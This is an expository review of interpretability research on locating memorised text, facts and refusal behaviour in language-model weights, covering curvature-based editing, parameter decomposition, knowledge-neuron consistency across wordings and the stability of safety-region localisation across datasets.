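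### What the model loses with its low-curvature directions

Merullo and colleagues rewrote each chosen matrix in the new coordinates, kept enough of the highest-curvature directions to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

They tested recitation on passages from the training data, where the model had to reproduce 48 tokens exactly, and on famous historical quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens. They compared K-FAC with BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask over single MLP weights to forget chosen passages, and with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD is the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, which it orders by size without using any data.

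| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Mask over single weights | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The mask over single weights removed passages like those it was trained on, but left most of the quotations. Removing directions affected both. This supports working with directions rather than single weights, but it is weaker evidence for using curvature in particular, because SVD, which uses no data, did almost as well. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived, compared with 39.6% for SVD. The best SVD edit was also in a different layer (layer 21), so neither edit shows that the memorised text is stored in the layers it changed. All three methods raised perplexity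 by about a fifth, a noticeable loss of general ability.

Merullo and colleagues then gave the K-FAC-edited model a range of other tests. The table shows how much of its original accuracy it kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
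| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be narrow. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On a harder multiple-choice test, its accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics but stayed at about 26% on computer science.

The effect also varied across facts. Accuracy barely changed for relations that the training data probably mentions often, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original for companies and their chief executives. The frequency ranking is rough, since it comes from an earlier model trained on different data. The pattern does fit the averaging argument, because a fact that comes up often contributes more to the average curvature. An edit that removed the city of a little-known monument might therefore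 leave the Eiffel Tower's city intact, even if the model stores both in the same way.

These results don't show that the model had memorised its arithmetic, because, as Merullo and colleagues point out, a low-curvature direction could also be part of a precise and sophisticated calculation that few texts need. The evidence about memorisation is clearer for image classifiers, because the researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can only learn by heart. After the edit, the classifier gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% the correct label, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

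Merullo and colleagues tried keeping between 60% and 90% of the curvature, in different layers and combinations of up to three layers. They used memorised passages to choose among these settings, so although the method ranks directions without a target set, they needed one to decide which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep. They tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They don't claim that the edit erases memories permanently, and when they changed the position of the prompts, the edited model correctly recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6.

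### Splitting the weights into components

K-FAC produces directions at right angles to one another, because eigenvectors always are. A network that packs many mechanisms into few dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so no set of eigenvectors will match them one to one. Parameter decomposition drops this restriction. It trains a set of components to meet three demands:

- The components add up to the original weights.
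- The model needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out the trivial solution of treating the whole network as a single component. That component would meet the first two requirements, because it would equal the original weights and would be the only one needed for any input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, then trained the few most important components to reproduce the network's output without the others. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the network's memory. The estimates also had the usual weaknesses of first-order scores. Researchers tested this version on toy networks with known mechanisms. Local loss landscape decomposition,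 a related 2025 method, relies on gradients throughout. It looks for simple directions in weight space, a few of which can be combined to rebuild the gradient of any one example.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, made two changes. It split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take far less memory. It also replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

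mask = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays fully on. If g is 0, it may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the network's output should stay the same. A penalty on g pushes the second network to call as few subcomponents important as it can.

Without the partial ablations, training could produce a separate component for every example in the dataset, each giving the right output on that example alone, plus one leftover component to make the sum correct. These components would reproduce every output without showing how the network works. Partial ablations rule out this solution because the supposedly unimportant components, when partly on, add their own outputs to the result and make it wrong.

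### Why adversarial ablations are a harder test

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that random ablations were not enough for language models. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also chooses r by gradient ascent to make the network's output as wrong as possible.

Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some prompt. Half of them add 0.01 to the logit of "Paris", and the other half subtract 0.01. With random values of r, the changes mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.09. An adversary can switch off all 500 that raise the logit and leave the others on, which lowers it by 5. Random sampling would practically never find this combination. The adversarial test therefore checks the worst case among the permitted ablations, while random sampling checks the average. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained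 a decomposition without the adversary, it passed tests with random ablations, but an adversary could make its predictions worse than random guessing.

The same example shows how the test can be too strict. If the 1,000 small effects are interference, the network isn't using these subcomponents, and they matter only in a particular combination. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch. Random interference differs from text to text, so the adversary can't exploit it across the whole batch with one choice of r. It can still exploit a systematic flaw, which shows up on many texts at once. They admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

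### The decomposition of a small language model

A decomposition published in May 2026 split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into subcomponents, leaving the word embeddings whole. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents allowed. An average token needed 205 of these 9,972, or about 2%.

Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate that the model had already reached 2.94 after only 12% of its training. The worst case depends on how long the adversary searches. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 11. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents therefore ruin the model when removed,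 although they are hard to find.

The difference between the tests is clearest for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that supports this answer. When they switched everything else off, they found a set of six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. With the same six, the probability rose to 0.969 under random ablations of the rest but fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablations. When they included the adversary in the search, they found a set of 150, which kept the probability at 0.443 in the worst case.

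The six subcomponents can produce "her" by themselves, partly by carrying the fact that a princess is female from one word to the next. They don't include the parts that suppress other answers, which an adversary can remove. The small set may be more useful than the larger one for changing the prediction, and ablating just one of the six from the full model does make "his" the top answer. But the small set is badly incomplete as an account of everything the prediction depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on other research that finds subnetworks with learned masks, since those masks have rarely been tested under partial or adversarial ablation.

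Most of the attention subcomponents for queries and keys have weights in all of the layer's heads. This is weak evidence that some mechanisms are distributed across heads. If they are, scoring or ablating heads one at a time would miss them too.

The researchers changed the write direction of one subcomponent that is important at the start of text emoticons such as ":)", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a model's weights, made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit when it was given 947 examples. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects on the surrounding text but more on text in general. The researchers say they picked this task because it looked easy for their method. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model,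 fine-tuning worked better when it changed just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

### How much the components depend on the run

If the components were the network's true parts, different training runs of the decomposition should find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from new random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart. The average similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score about 0.13. For whole subcomponents, combining both directions, it was 0.28. The runs agree far more than chance but don't find the same set. The researchers suggest that many equally faithful decompositions may exist, in which case two localisations could disagree without either being wrong.

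The results also depend on settings, and the penalty on importance is among the most sensitive. If it is too high, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents count as important. The learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary also usually need a lot of tuning. The number of subcomponents allowed matters much less, since varying it from half to four times the usual number hardly changed how many the decomposition used. This is a good sign, because other ways of splitting up a network tend to produce ever narrower pieces when more pieces are allowed. Another limit, mentioned in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is that mechanisms in the same layer are hard to separate if they are active on every token.

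The largest obstacle is the compute required. Based on its listed dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps decompose. Training took 400,000 steps.

### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, an ICML workshop paper, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the part of a model that handles a chosen target set. They train the decomposition on both the target set and general text. Each matrix also gets a catch-all component, equal to the original weights minus the subcomponents. This component always stays on for general text, but the adversary may ablate it on target text, so the subcomponents have to produce the output there without it.

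The general text serves as a control set. Without it, the subcomponents would only have to behave correctly on inputs like those in the target set, and their effect on other inputs would be arbitrary. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried leaving it out. The resulting subcomponents reproduced the target outputs, but ablating any of them badly damaged the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Their first test on a language model used the 67-million-parameter model and two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents. Of these, 69 closely matched subcomponents from separate decompositions of the two prompts: 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one, and 32 both. The full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 subcomponents on these prompts. The joint decomposition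 has fewer partly because subcomponents that are always active together in the target set can merge into one. The target set therefore affects how finely the method divides the model, as well as which part it selects.

They then decomposed everything the model uses for CSS, the language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried, including English. It often just repeated one word, such as "the".

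The 1,638 subcomponents are therefore roughly sufficient for CSS, but many are also active on other text, so deleting them all would damage much more than CSS predictions. To find subcomponents specific to CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey shortlisted those that are often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One of these predicts units such as "px" after a number. Another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating the examples they report made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on the other languages unchanged.

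The editing experiment used a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. The numpy and pandas prompts gave 248 subcomponents. Ablating those specific to one prompt completely stopped the model from predicting that prompt's abbreviation, while predictions on other text barely changed, with a divergence below 0.01. Swapping the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most general text, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

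The swap is better evidence than the ablation, because the training never rewarded the subcomponents for working in new combinations. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the result from many attempts. But they acknowledge that a three-token prompt with one fixed completion is an easy case, and they expect editing knowledge about the world to take more work. A fact about the Eiffel Tower can be worded in many ways, and a target set with only some of these wordings might miss part of what the model uses.

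Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to remove knowledge. Like a learned mask penalised for size, a decomposition may keep only one of two mechanisms that can each supply an answer, and leave the other in the catch-all component. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this with a toy model they trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. The decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. They then looked for signs of the same problem in the language models by checking whether ablating a subcomponent did much less damage in the full model than in the extracted part. They found none for numpy and pandas, but some for CSS. This check can only detect backups that compensate almost completely.

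## How questions, statements and facts about places flag different parameters

Ideally, a statement and a question about which city the Eiffel Tower is in would flag the same parameters, although the model's computation is partly different for each. Researchers have mostly compared different wordings of a statement, and even these often flag different neurons.

### One fact in several wordings

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) located neurons separately for each wording of a fact. The wordings were sentences to complete, from a dataset called ParaRel that has several for each fact. They used three scoring methods, including Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients, and calculated for each fact

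consistency = neurons flagged for at least two wordings ÷ neurons flagged for any wording

For example, if three wordings flag the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}, only one of the eight neurons, a, appears more than once, so the consistency is 1/8. The IoU is 0, because no neuron appears in all three sets.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These shares depend on the threshold. With a threshold derived from the distribution of scores, the share rises to 53% in GPT-2 and falls to 70% in LLaMA3-8b. The average scores are easier to interpret. With Dai and colleagues' method, the published group averages imply an overall consistency of about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in LLaMA2-7b and 0.05 in LLaMA3-8b. Even the "consistent"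 facts in LLaMA3-8b average 0.16.

Low consistency could come from the scoring method rather than the model, since a slight change in a neuron's score can move it across the cut-off. Chen and colleagues therefore suppressed or enhanced several sets of neurons while the model completed one wording, and measured the probability of the right answer. Changing the neurons located with that wording had a large effect. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons located with the other wordings had much less effect, and changing those shared by all the other wordings had especially little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons located for these facts depend on the query and not the fact.

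The result for the shared neurons is weak evidence, because an inconsistent fact has few shared neurons by definition. The result for all the neurons from the other wordings is stronger evidence, because that set is normally larger than the set from a single wording.

They also set the weights of flagged neurons to zero. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8b. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

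| Facts | Neurons removed | Erased for the same wording | Erased for other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
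| Inconsistent | High and steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, removing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the other wordings. Removing the neurons found with every wording did affect them, but also doubled the model's perplexity. For the last row, Chen and colleagues chose neurons by their average score across wordings minus a penalty for variation. Removing these erased the fact for other wordings almost as often as for a consistent fact, with little damage elsewhere. So the wordings of an inconsistent fact share useful neurons, many of which are missed when each wording is scored separately. This suggests that which neurons matter depends only partly on how the query is worded.

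Attention seems to help determine which neurons a wording activates. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the strongest attention scores, the neurons located with the current wording became much less active, while the activity of those located with other wordings barely changed.

### Short and long answers

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares models' answers to the same questions in short form, asked one at a time, and in long form, with five related questions in one prompt. The two forms therefore differ in the number of questions as well as the length of the answer. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

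To see whether the two versions used the same components, they set each attention head and MLP layer to zero in turn, in four Qwen models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each token of an answer, they calculated

importance = (original logit − logit after ablation) ÷ original logit

They then collected components in order of importance until the set recovered at least 90% of the original logit. They paired the most similar tokens and compared the sets for the short and long answers. The model got half of the 240 facts right both times and the other half right only once.

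| Overlap between the short and long answers | Right both times | Right only once |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Shared components as a share of the smaller set | 0.552 | 0.499 |

Even when the model was right both times, fewer than a third of the components flagged for either answer were flagged for both. The importance rankings were much more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.909 for attention heads. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from components close to the cut-off, although heads that matter for neither answer could also raise the correlation. A classifier using six similarity measures predicted with 76% accuracy (78% according to the abstract) whether the model would be right both times, where guessing would give 50%.

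The gap between the two columns is small and may have a simpler explanation. When the model gets only one of its two answers right, the answers usually contain different words, and producing different words may take different components. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also don't report the overlap between two unrelated questions, which would show whether 0.316 is high or low. Their importance measure is flawed too, because it counts a component as important if ablating it lowers every logit equally, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

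### Why the form of the target data matters

If the response is a full sentence, most of the loss can come from words other than the answer. Suppose the losses on the six words of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" are 1.2, 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. "Paris" contributes only 5% of the total. Most of the total comes from beginning with "The" instead of "It" or "Paris", so weights that control phrasing could rank above weights that help recall the city. Computing the loss on "Paris" alone avoids this.

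The position of the answer matters because most language models predict each word only from the words before it. In "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", the model has to predict "Paris" before the tower is mentioned, so the loss on that word depends little on whether the model has stored the tower's location. The loss on "Eiffel" measures the reverse association, from the city to its landmark. BERT predicts a blanked-out word from the text on both sides, so it doesn't have this restriction.

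Two wordings can also give different scores because the model is more confident with one of them. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of the correct word is −(1 − p), where p is that word's probability. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after the statement and 0.80 after the question, the slopes are −0.01 and −0.20. A weight that adds the same amount to the logit in both cases would get a first-order score 20 times as large on the question. Ranking the weights separately for each wording removes an overall difference in scale, but subtracting one set of scores from the other does not.

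The words just before the answer can determine whether a model produces a fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the same invented facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". They had previously trained one copy on other facts in five forms, including questions, and the other on those facts only as statements. Both copies then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. After "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both copies' training, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second 0.0%.

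The second copy had learned the facts, because changing its activations was enough to recover them. Jang and colleagues took the hidden vector just before the answer in the statement and put it in the same place in the failing prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. It still reached 95.1% when they took the vector from a statement about a different country's capital, and 94.6% when they took it from one about a currency. The wording therefore contributes largely the same thing for different facts.

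The loss on the failing prompt would be high, and the weights with large gradients might be ones that could make the model respond to the prompt's form, which need not be the weights that store the capital. The case is clear because the facts were invented and the models were small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, the list form already worked 60.3% of the time without changing the activations.

How well a method removes knowledge also depends on the form of the test. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained a model to refuse questions about well-known people. The probability of the original answer fell by 58% on questions, 34% on sentences with a blank and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. A second method, which lowers the probability of text about a person, reduced the answer's probability by 49% on sentences with a blank and 20% on multiple-choice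 questions. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, and making "1947" less likely doesn't necessarily make "B" less likely. These results measure only the model's outputs after training, so they don't show which weights differ between forms.

### How a matched control question cancels the shared part

A matched control question requires the same reading, retrieval and formatting as the target question, except for the part the researcher wants to isolate. For "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", one control is "In which city is the Colosseum?", answered with the single word "Rome".

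Suppose that five weights have these scores.

| Weight | What it helps with | Tower, statement | Tower, question | Colosseum, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any English text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | Reading a question | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | Continuing a statement | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Recalling the city of any landmark | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | Linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The top three weights are A, C and D on the statement, and A, B and D on the question. The two sets have an IoU of 0.5, but neither contains E, the only weight specific to the fact. Subtracting the scores for the Colosseum question from those for the Eiffel Tower question leaves only E, and so does the same subtraction with two statements. If a statement about the Colosseum were the control for the Eiffel Tower question, B would keep its score of 4 and rank above E.

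If the control were a question about the tower's height, both D and E would remain. Removing D would destroy the answer and the answers for many other landmarks.

Subtraction can fail if the researcher takes absolute values first. A weight that pushes both answers towards "Paris" might have a signed score of +2 on the Eiffel Tower question and −2 on the Colosseum question. The signed scores differ by 4, but the absolute values differ by 0, so the researcher would miss the weight.

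Ju, Xing and Zeng (2023), in *KLoB*, apply a similar correction to the overlap between flagged sets. Their benchmark has three criteria for a method that locates facts:

- Consistency: different wordings of a fact should lead to the same parameters.
- Relevance: a fact should overlap more with a chain of facts that includes it than with unrelated facts.
- Unbiasedness: scores should be more even on random words than on sentences that state a fact.

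For the first two, they measure

relative similarity = (overlap for the same or related facts − overlap with facts in general) ÷ (1 − overlap with facts in general)

and replace negative values with 0. If three wordings of a fact share 60% of their flagged parameters on average, but any two facts share 50%, the relative similarity is only 0.2. Raw overlap would give the method credit for flagging the same general-purpose weights every time.

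The third criterion is less convincing because Ju and colleagues measure evenness by the standard deviation of the scores, without dividing by their average. Halving every score would halve the standard deviation, so a method could pass just because its scores are smaller on random words.

KLoB puts the answer at the end of every sentence, so it works for both GPT-style models and BERT. Its three wordings for a location are all statements: "[X] is located in [Y]", "[X] can be found in [Y]" and "The location of [X] is [Y]". The paper gives no scores for existing methods. Chen and colleagues give scores, but for neurons rather than single weights, and they didn't compare questions with statements either. So it is still unclear how much single-weight scores differ between a question and a statement of the same fact.

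### Countries and continents

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied how models answer questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They changed the model's activations, rather than its weights, to separate information about what the question asks from information about the answer.

In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers. They recorded the hidden vector at the end of the question after each layer. They then averaged the vectors for each of three continents, using two countries per continent. The differences between these averages define a plane, which they used to measure what information about the continent the vector contains.

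They then compared pairs of questions, such as one about Kenya and one about China. They took the difference between the two vectors and removed the parts in the continent plane and along a direction associated with choosing between items in a list. The remaining direction distinguishes a request about Kenya from one about China. If Kenya is at +3 along this direction and China at −3, *deletion* moves Kenya to 0 and *reversal* moves it to −3. They built the direction from one wording of the question and tested it on two others.

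Any sufficiently large change to a hidden vector could damage the answer. For each deletion or reversal, they therefore made eight random changes of the same length and calculated

effect = average damage from the real change − largest average damage from any of the eight random changes

They measured two kinds of damage. Damage to the answer is the drop in the right continent's log-probability advantage over the other country's continent. For damage to the later knowledge state, they compared how close a later vector, projected onto the plane, is to the averages for the two continents. A change that made the model retrieve the wrong continent should affect both measures, while one that only disrupted the output of the word "Africa" could damage the answer without affecting the second measure.

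Wei and colleagues used three pairs of countries to choose the layers, then tested 24 new pairs. They changed the vector after layer 32 and measured the knowledge state after layer 36. The two measures have different units, so their sizes can't be compared.

| Change | Damage measured | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Answer | 2.4 | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| Reversal | Answer | 7.2 | 5.4 to 8.6 |
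| Deletion | Later knowledge state | 1,103 | −62 to 2,134 |
| Reversal | Later knowledge state | 6,271 | 3,408 to 8,771 |

Reversal damaged both the answer and the knowledge state, so pushing the vector towards another country's request can steer the later state towards that country's continent. Deletion damaged the answer, but its effect on the knowledge state is uncertain because the interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that retrieving the continent depends on this direction. The changes rarely altered the model's choice. It still preferred the right continent on all 96 questions after deletion, and on 81 after reversal. Layer 36 is the last layer before the output, so the "knowledge state" there may partly reflect the choice of word.

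The direction distinguished the two countries from the first layer onwards, but changing it had a clear effect on the answer only from layer 28. A probe at an early layer would have found the information long before the answer measurably depended on it.

The result also depends on how the researchers construct the direction. In a related task that named two countries and asked about one, deleting a direction built for each pair still had a large effect in the last five layers. Deleting a single direction shared by all pairs did less damage there than the strongest random change. But deleting the pair's own direction changed the vector about five times as much as deleting the shared one, which may explain the difference.

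Wei and colleagues also tested whether the format of the answer matters. They found a change that moved the vector from one continent to another when the model answered with names such as "Africa". In all three models, the same change also shifted adjective answers, for example from "African" towards "Asian". But when the prompt assigned each continent an arbitrary code, the change worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use reliably. The measured component therefore depends at least partly on how the model has to express the continent.

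All the main questions are about countries and continents, so this study can't show whether facts about places differ from other facts. Jang and colleagues trained the same model on five kinds of fact, which allows a limited comparison. The copy trained only on statements almost always failed with the list form on capitals (0.2% correct), currencies (0.4%), founders (0.1%) and populations (3.8%). It did better on birth years (34.4%), perhaps because years often follow a colon. Capitals therefore behaved like most of the other facts, but this is evidence about retrieval, not about where the parameters are.

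Some research assigns neurons to places or to relations between them. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the 3,000 highest-ranked neurons for relations and for concepts in a 13-billion-parameter model. Most are specific to one or the other. But the neurons for the relation between a landmark and its continent overlap with those for the concept "landmark", and the neurons for company headquarters overlap with those for "city". A target set about landmarks could therefore flag neurons that respond to landmarks in general. A control fact that concerns a landmark but not its location, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, would help to rule these neurons out.

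*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) assigns named places to single neurons in a model's first few layers. It marks many of these assignments as untrustworthy, including those for Berlin, Italy and California. It also assigns Japan and the Empire of Japan to the same neuron. A neuron like this may help the model recognise a name without storing where the place is.

### New names and changed facts

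Gradients can also differ between kinds of knowledge that go out of date. Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, compared facts whose answers change over time with mentions of people and things that appeared only after a model was trained. They computed the loss only on the words that name the answer or the new entity. They then divided the size of the gradient in each attention and MLP block of two GPT-2 models by its average size on ordinary Wikipedia text.

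They report that the two kinds of knowledge produce large gradients in different groups of layers. They show this in plots but don't quantify the difference. They describe the gradients for both kinds as largest in the early and middle layers, and larger in attention blocks than in MLPs.

The gradients on the chosen words were 4 to 15 times as large as those on ordinary text, but this doesn't show that the words involve specialised parameters. Fernandez and colleagues averaged the gradient over a few tokens for the chosen words and over a whole text for ordinary text. If the gradients from different tokens were unrelated, the size of their average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens. An average over 4 tokens would then be five times as large as one over 100.

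The gradient also can't show where the model stores knowledge about new names, because the model hasn't learned it yet. It shows which weights would change most to reduce the loss.

Fernandez and colleagues then trained the smaller GPT-2 model on a year of Wikipedia edits, updating only the blocks with above-average gradients for changed facts. Perplexity on changed facts was 74.6, compared with 83.4 when they trained every block. Perplexity on new names was also lower, at 65.1 compared with 72.4, which suggests that the chosen blocks aren't specific to changed facts. Before any training on the edits, perplexity on new names was 62.6, so freezing the other blocks limited the damage from training without helping the model learn the names. The researchers didn't compare these blocks with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

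### Grammar flags "knowledge neurons" too

Methods designed to locate facts also flag neurons when the target data contain no facts to recall. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammatical agreement in BERT, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model must choose "those" over "that" because the noun is plural.

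The method flagged one neuron for singular words and another for plural words. The plural neuron appeared for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". The singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Both were in the top layers of BERT, where the method also finds neurons for facts. (As with facts, the small number of neurons is partly a result of adjusting the threshold.)

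Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can be used with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, Niu and colleagues suggest that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form.

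Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store patterns for producing words, which don't amount to knowledge. Their results don't rule out that MLPs also store facts, because a network could use the same kind of mechanism for grammar and for capital cities. But they do show that a flagged neuron doesn't necessarily store facts. The method measures a neuron's influence on the probability of a word, whether that word is "those" or "Paris".

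In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found a more direct problem in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. He applied the same method to 20 factual prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, so they can't be specific to any one of these facts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh suggests that these neurons push predictions towards common words such as "the", and that the facts reach this layer through attention. The experiment covers only one layer of a small model, and he found no comparable group of neurons in the earlier layers.

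## How far the flagged parameters change with the dataset

Refusing harmful requests is a much broader behaviour than recalling one fact, and several public collections of harmful requests can represent it. Li and colleagues tested whether four published methods meet their condition of convergent identifiability, which requires different datasets to lead to the same parameters. They used ten datasets for most of the methods and concluded that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. The overlap they measured is lower than a developer would want, but their main figures are easy to misread because ten sets can share most of their members and still have a low IoU.

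### Ten datasets of harmful requests

The first method scores single weights, with either SNIP or Wanda. SafeNeuron scores neurons by how much the model's internal representation of a harmful request changes without them, and keeps those that consistently rank high across requests. NLSR uses LoRA to fine-tune the model to be safer, then flags the largest numbers in the small matrices that LoRA adds. The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for whole layers and needs a different test.

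For each method, the first of the ten datasets was the one its original researchers had used. For SNIP and Wanda, this was a sample of harmful instructions from AdvBench, paired with short refusals. The other nine had the same size and format and were sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, a larger collection of questions and answers labelled with the type and severity of harm. The ten datasets therefore came from at most two sources, and for NLSR they all came from PKU-SafeRLHF.

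Li and colleagues ran these methods on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They calculated a ten-way IoU, which is the number of members found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one. They then removed everything the same method flagged on ordinary instructions and recalculated the IoU.

| Method | What it flags | Examples per dataset | Ten-way IoU | Ten-way IoU after removal |
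|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights added by LoRA | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU was 0.29 for the top 1% of weights in each matrix and 0.42 for the top 9%. Redrawing the AdvBench sample with five different seeds changed these figures by less than 0.01, so the ten-way IoU is reproducible.

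NLSR's figure of 0.01 comes from Mistral-7B. One possible reason it is so low is that LoRA adds the product of two matrices to the model, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change the model in nearly the same way and still put their largest numbers in different places in those matrices.

### What a ten-way overlap of 0.29 means

Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's weights share about 0.01% of the weights and together cover 1.99%, so their IoU is about 0.005. For ten random sets, the IoU is practically zero. SNIP's IoU of 0.29 is far higher than chance.

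It can also coexist with a large common core. Suppose that each of ten sets has 100 members, 80 of which are in every set and 20 of which are in no other set. The ten sets have 80 members in common and 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 altogether, so the ten-way IoU is 0.29. Any two of them have 80 members in common out of 120, an IoU of 0.67. In general, if a share c of each set is common to all n sets and the rest is unique to each, then

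n-way IoU = c / (c + n·(1 − c))

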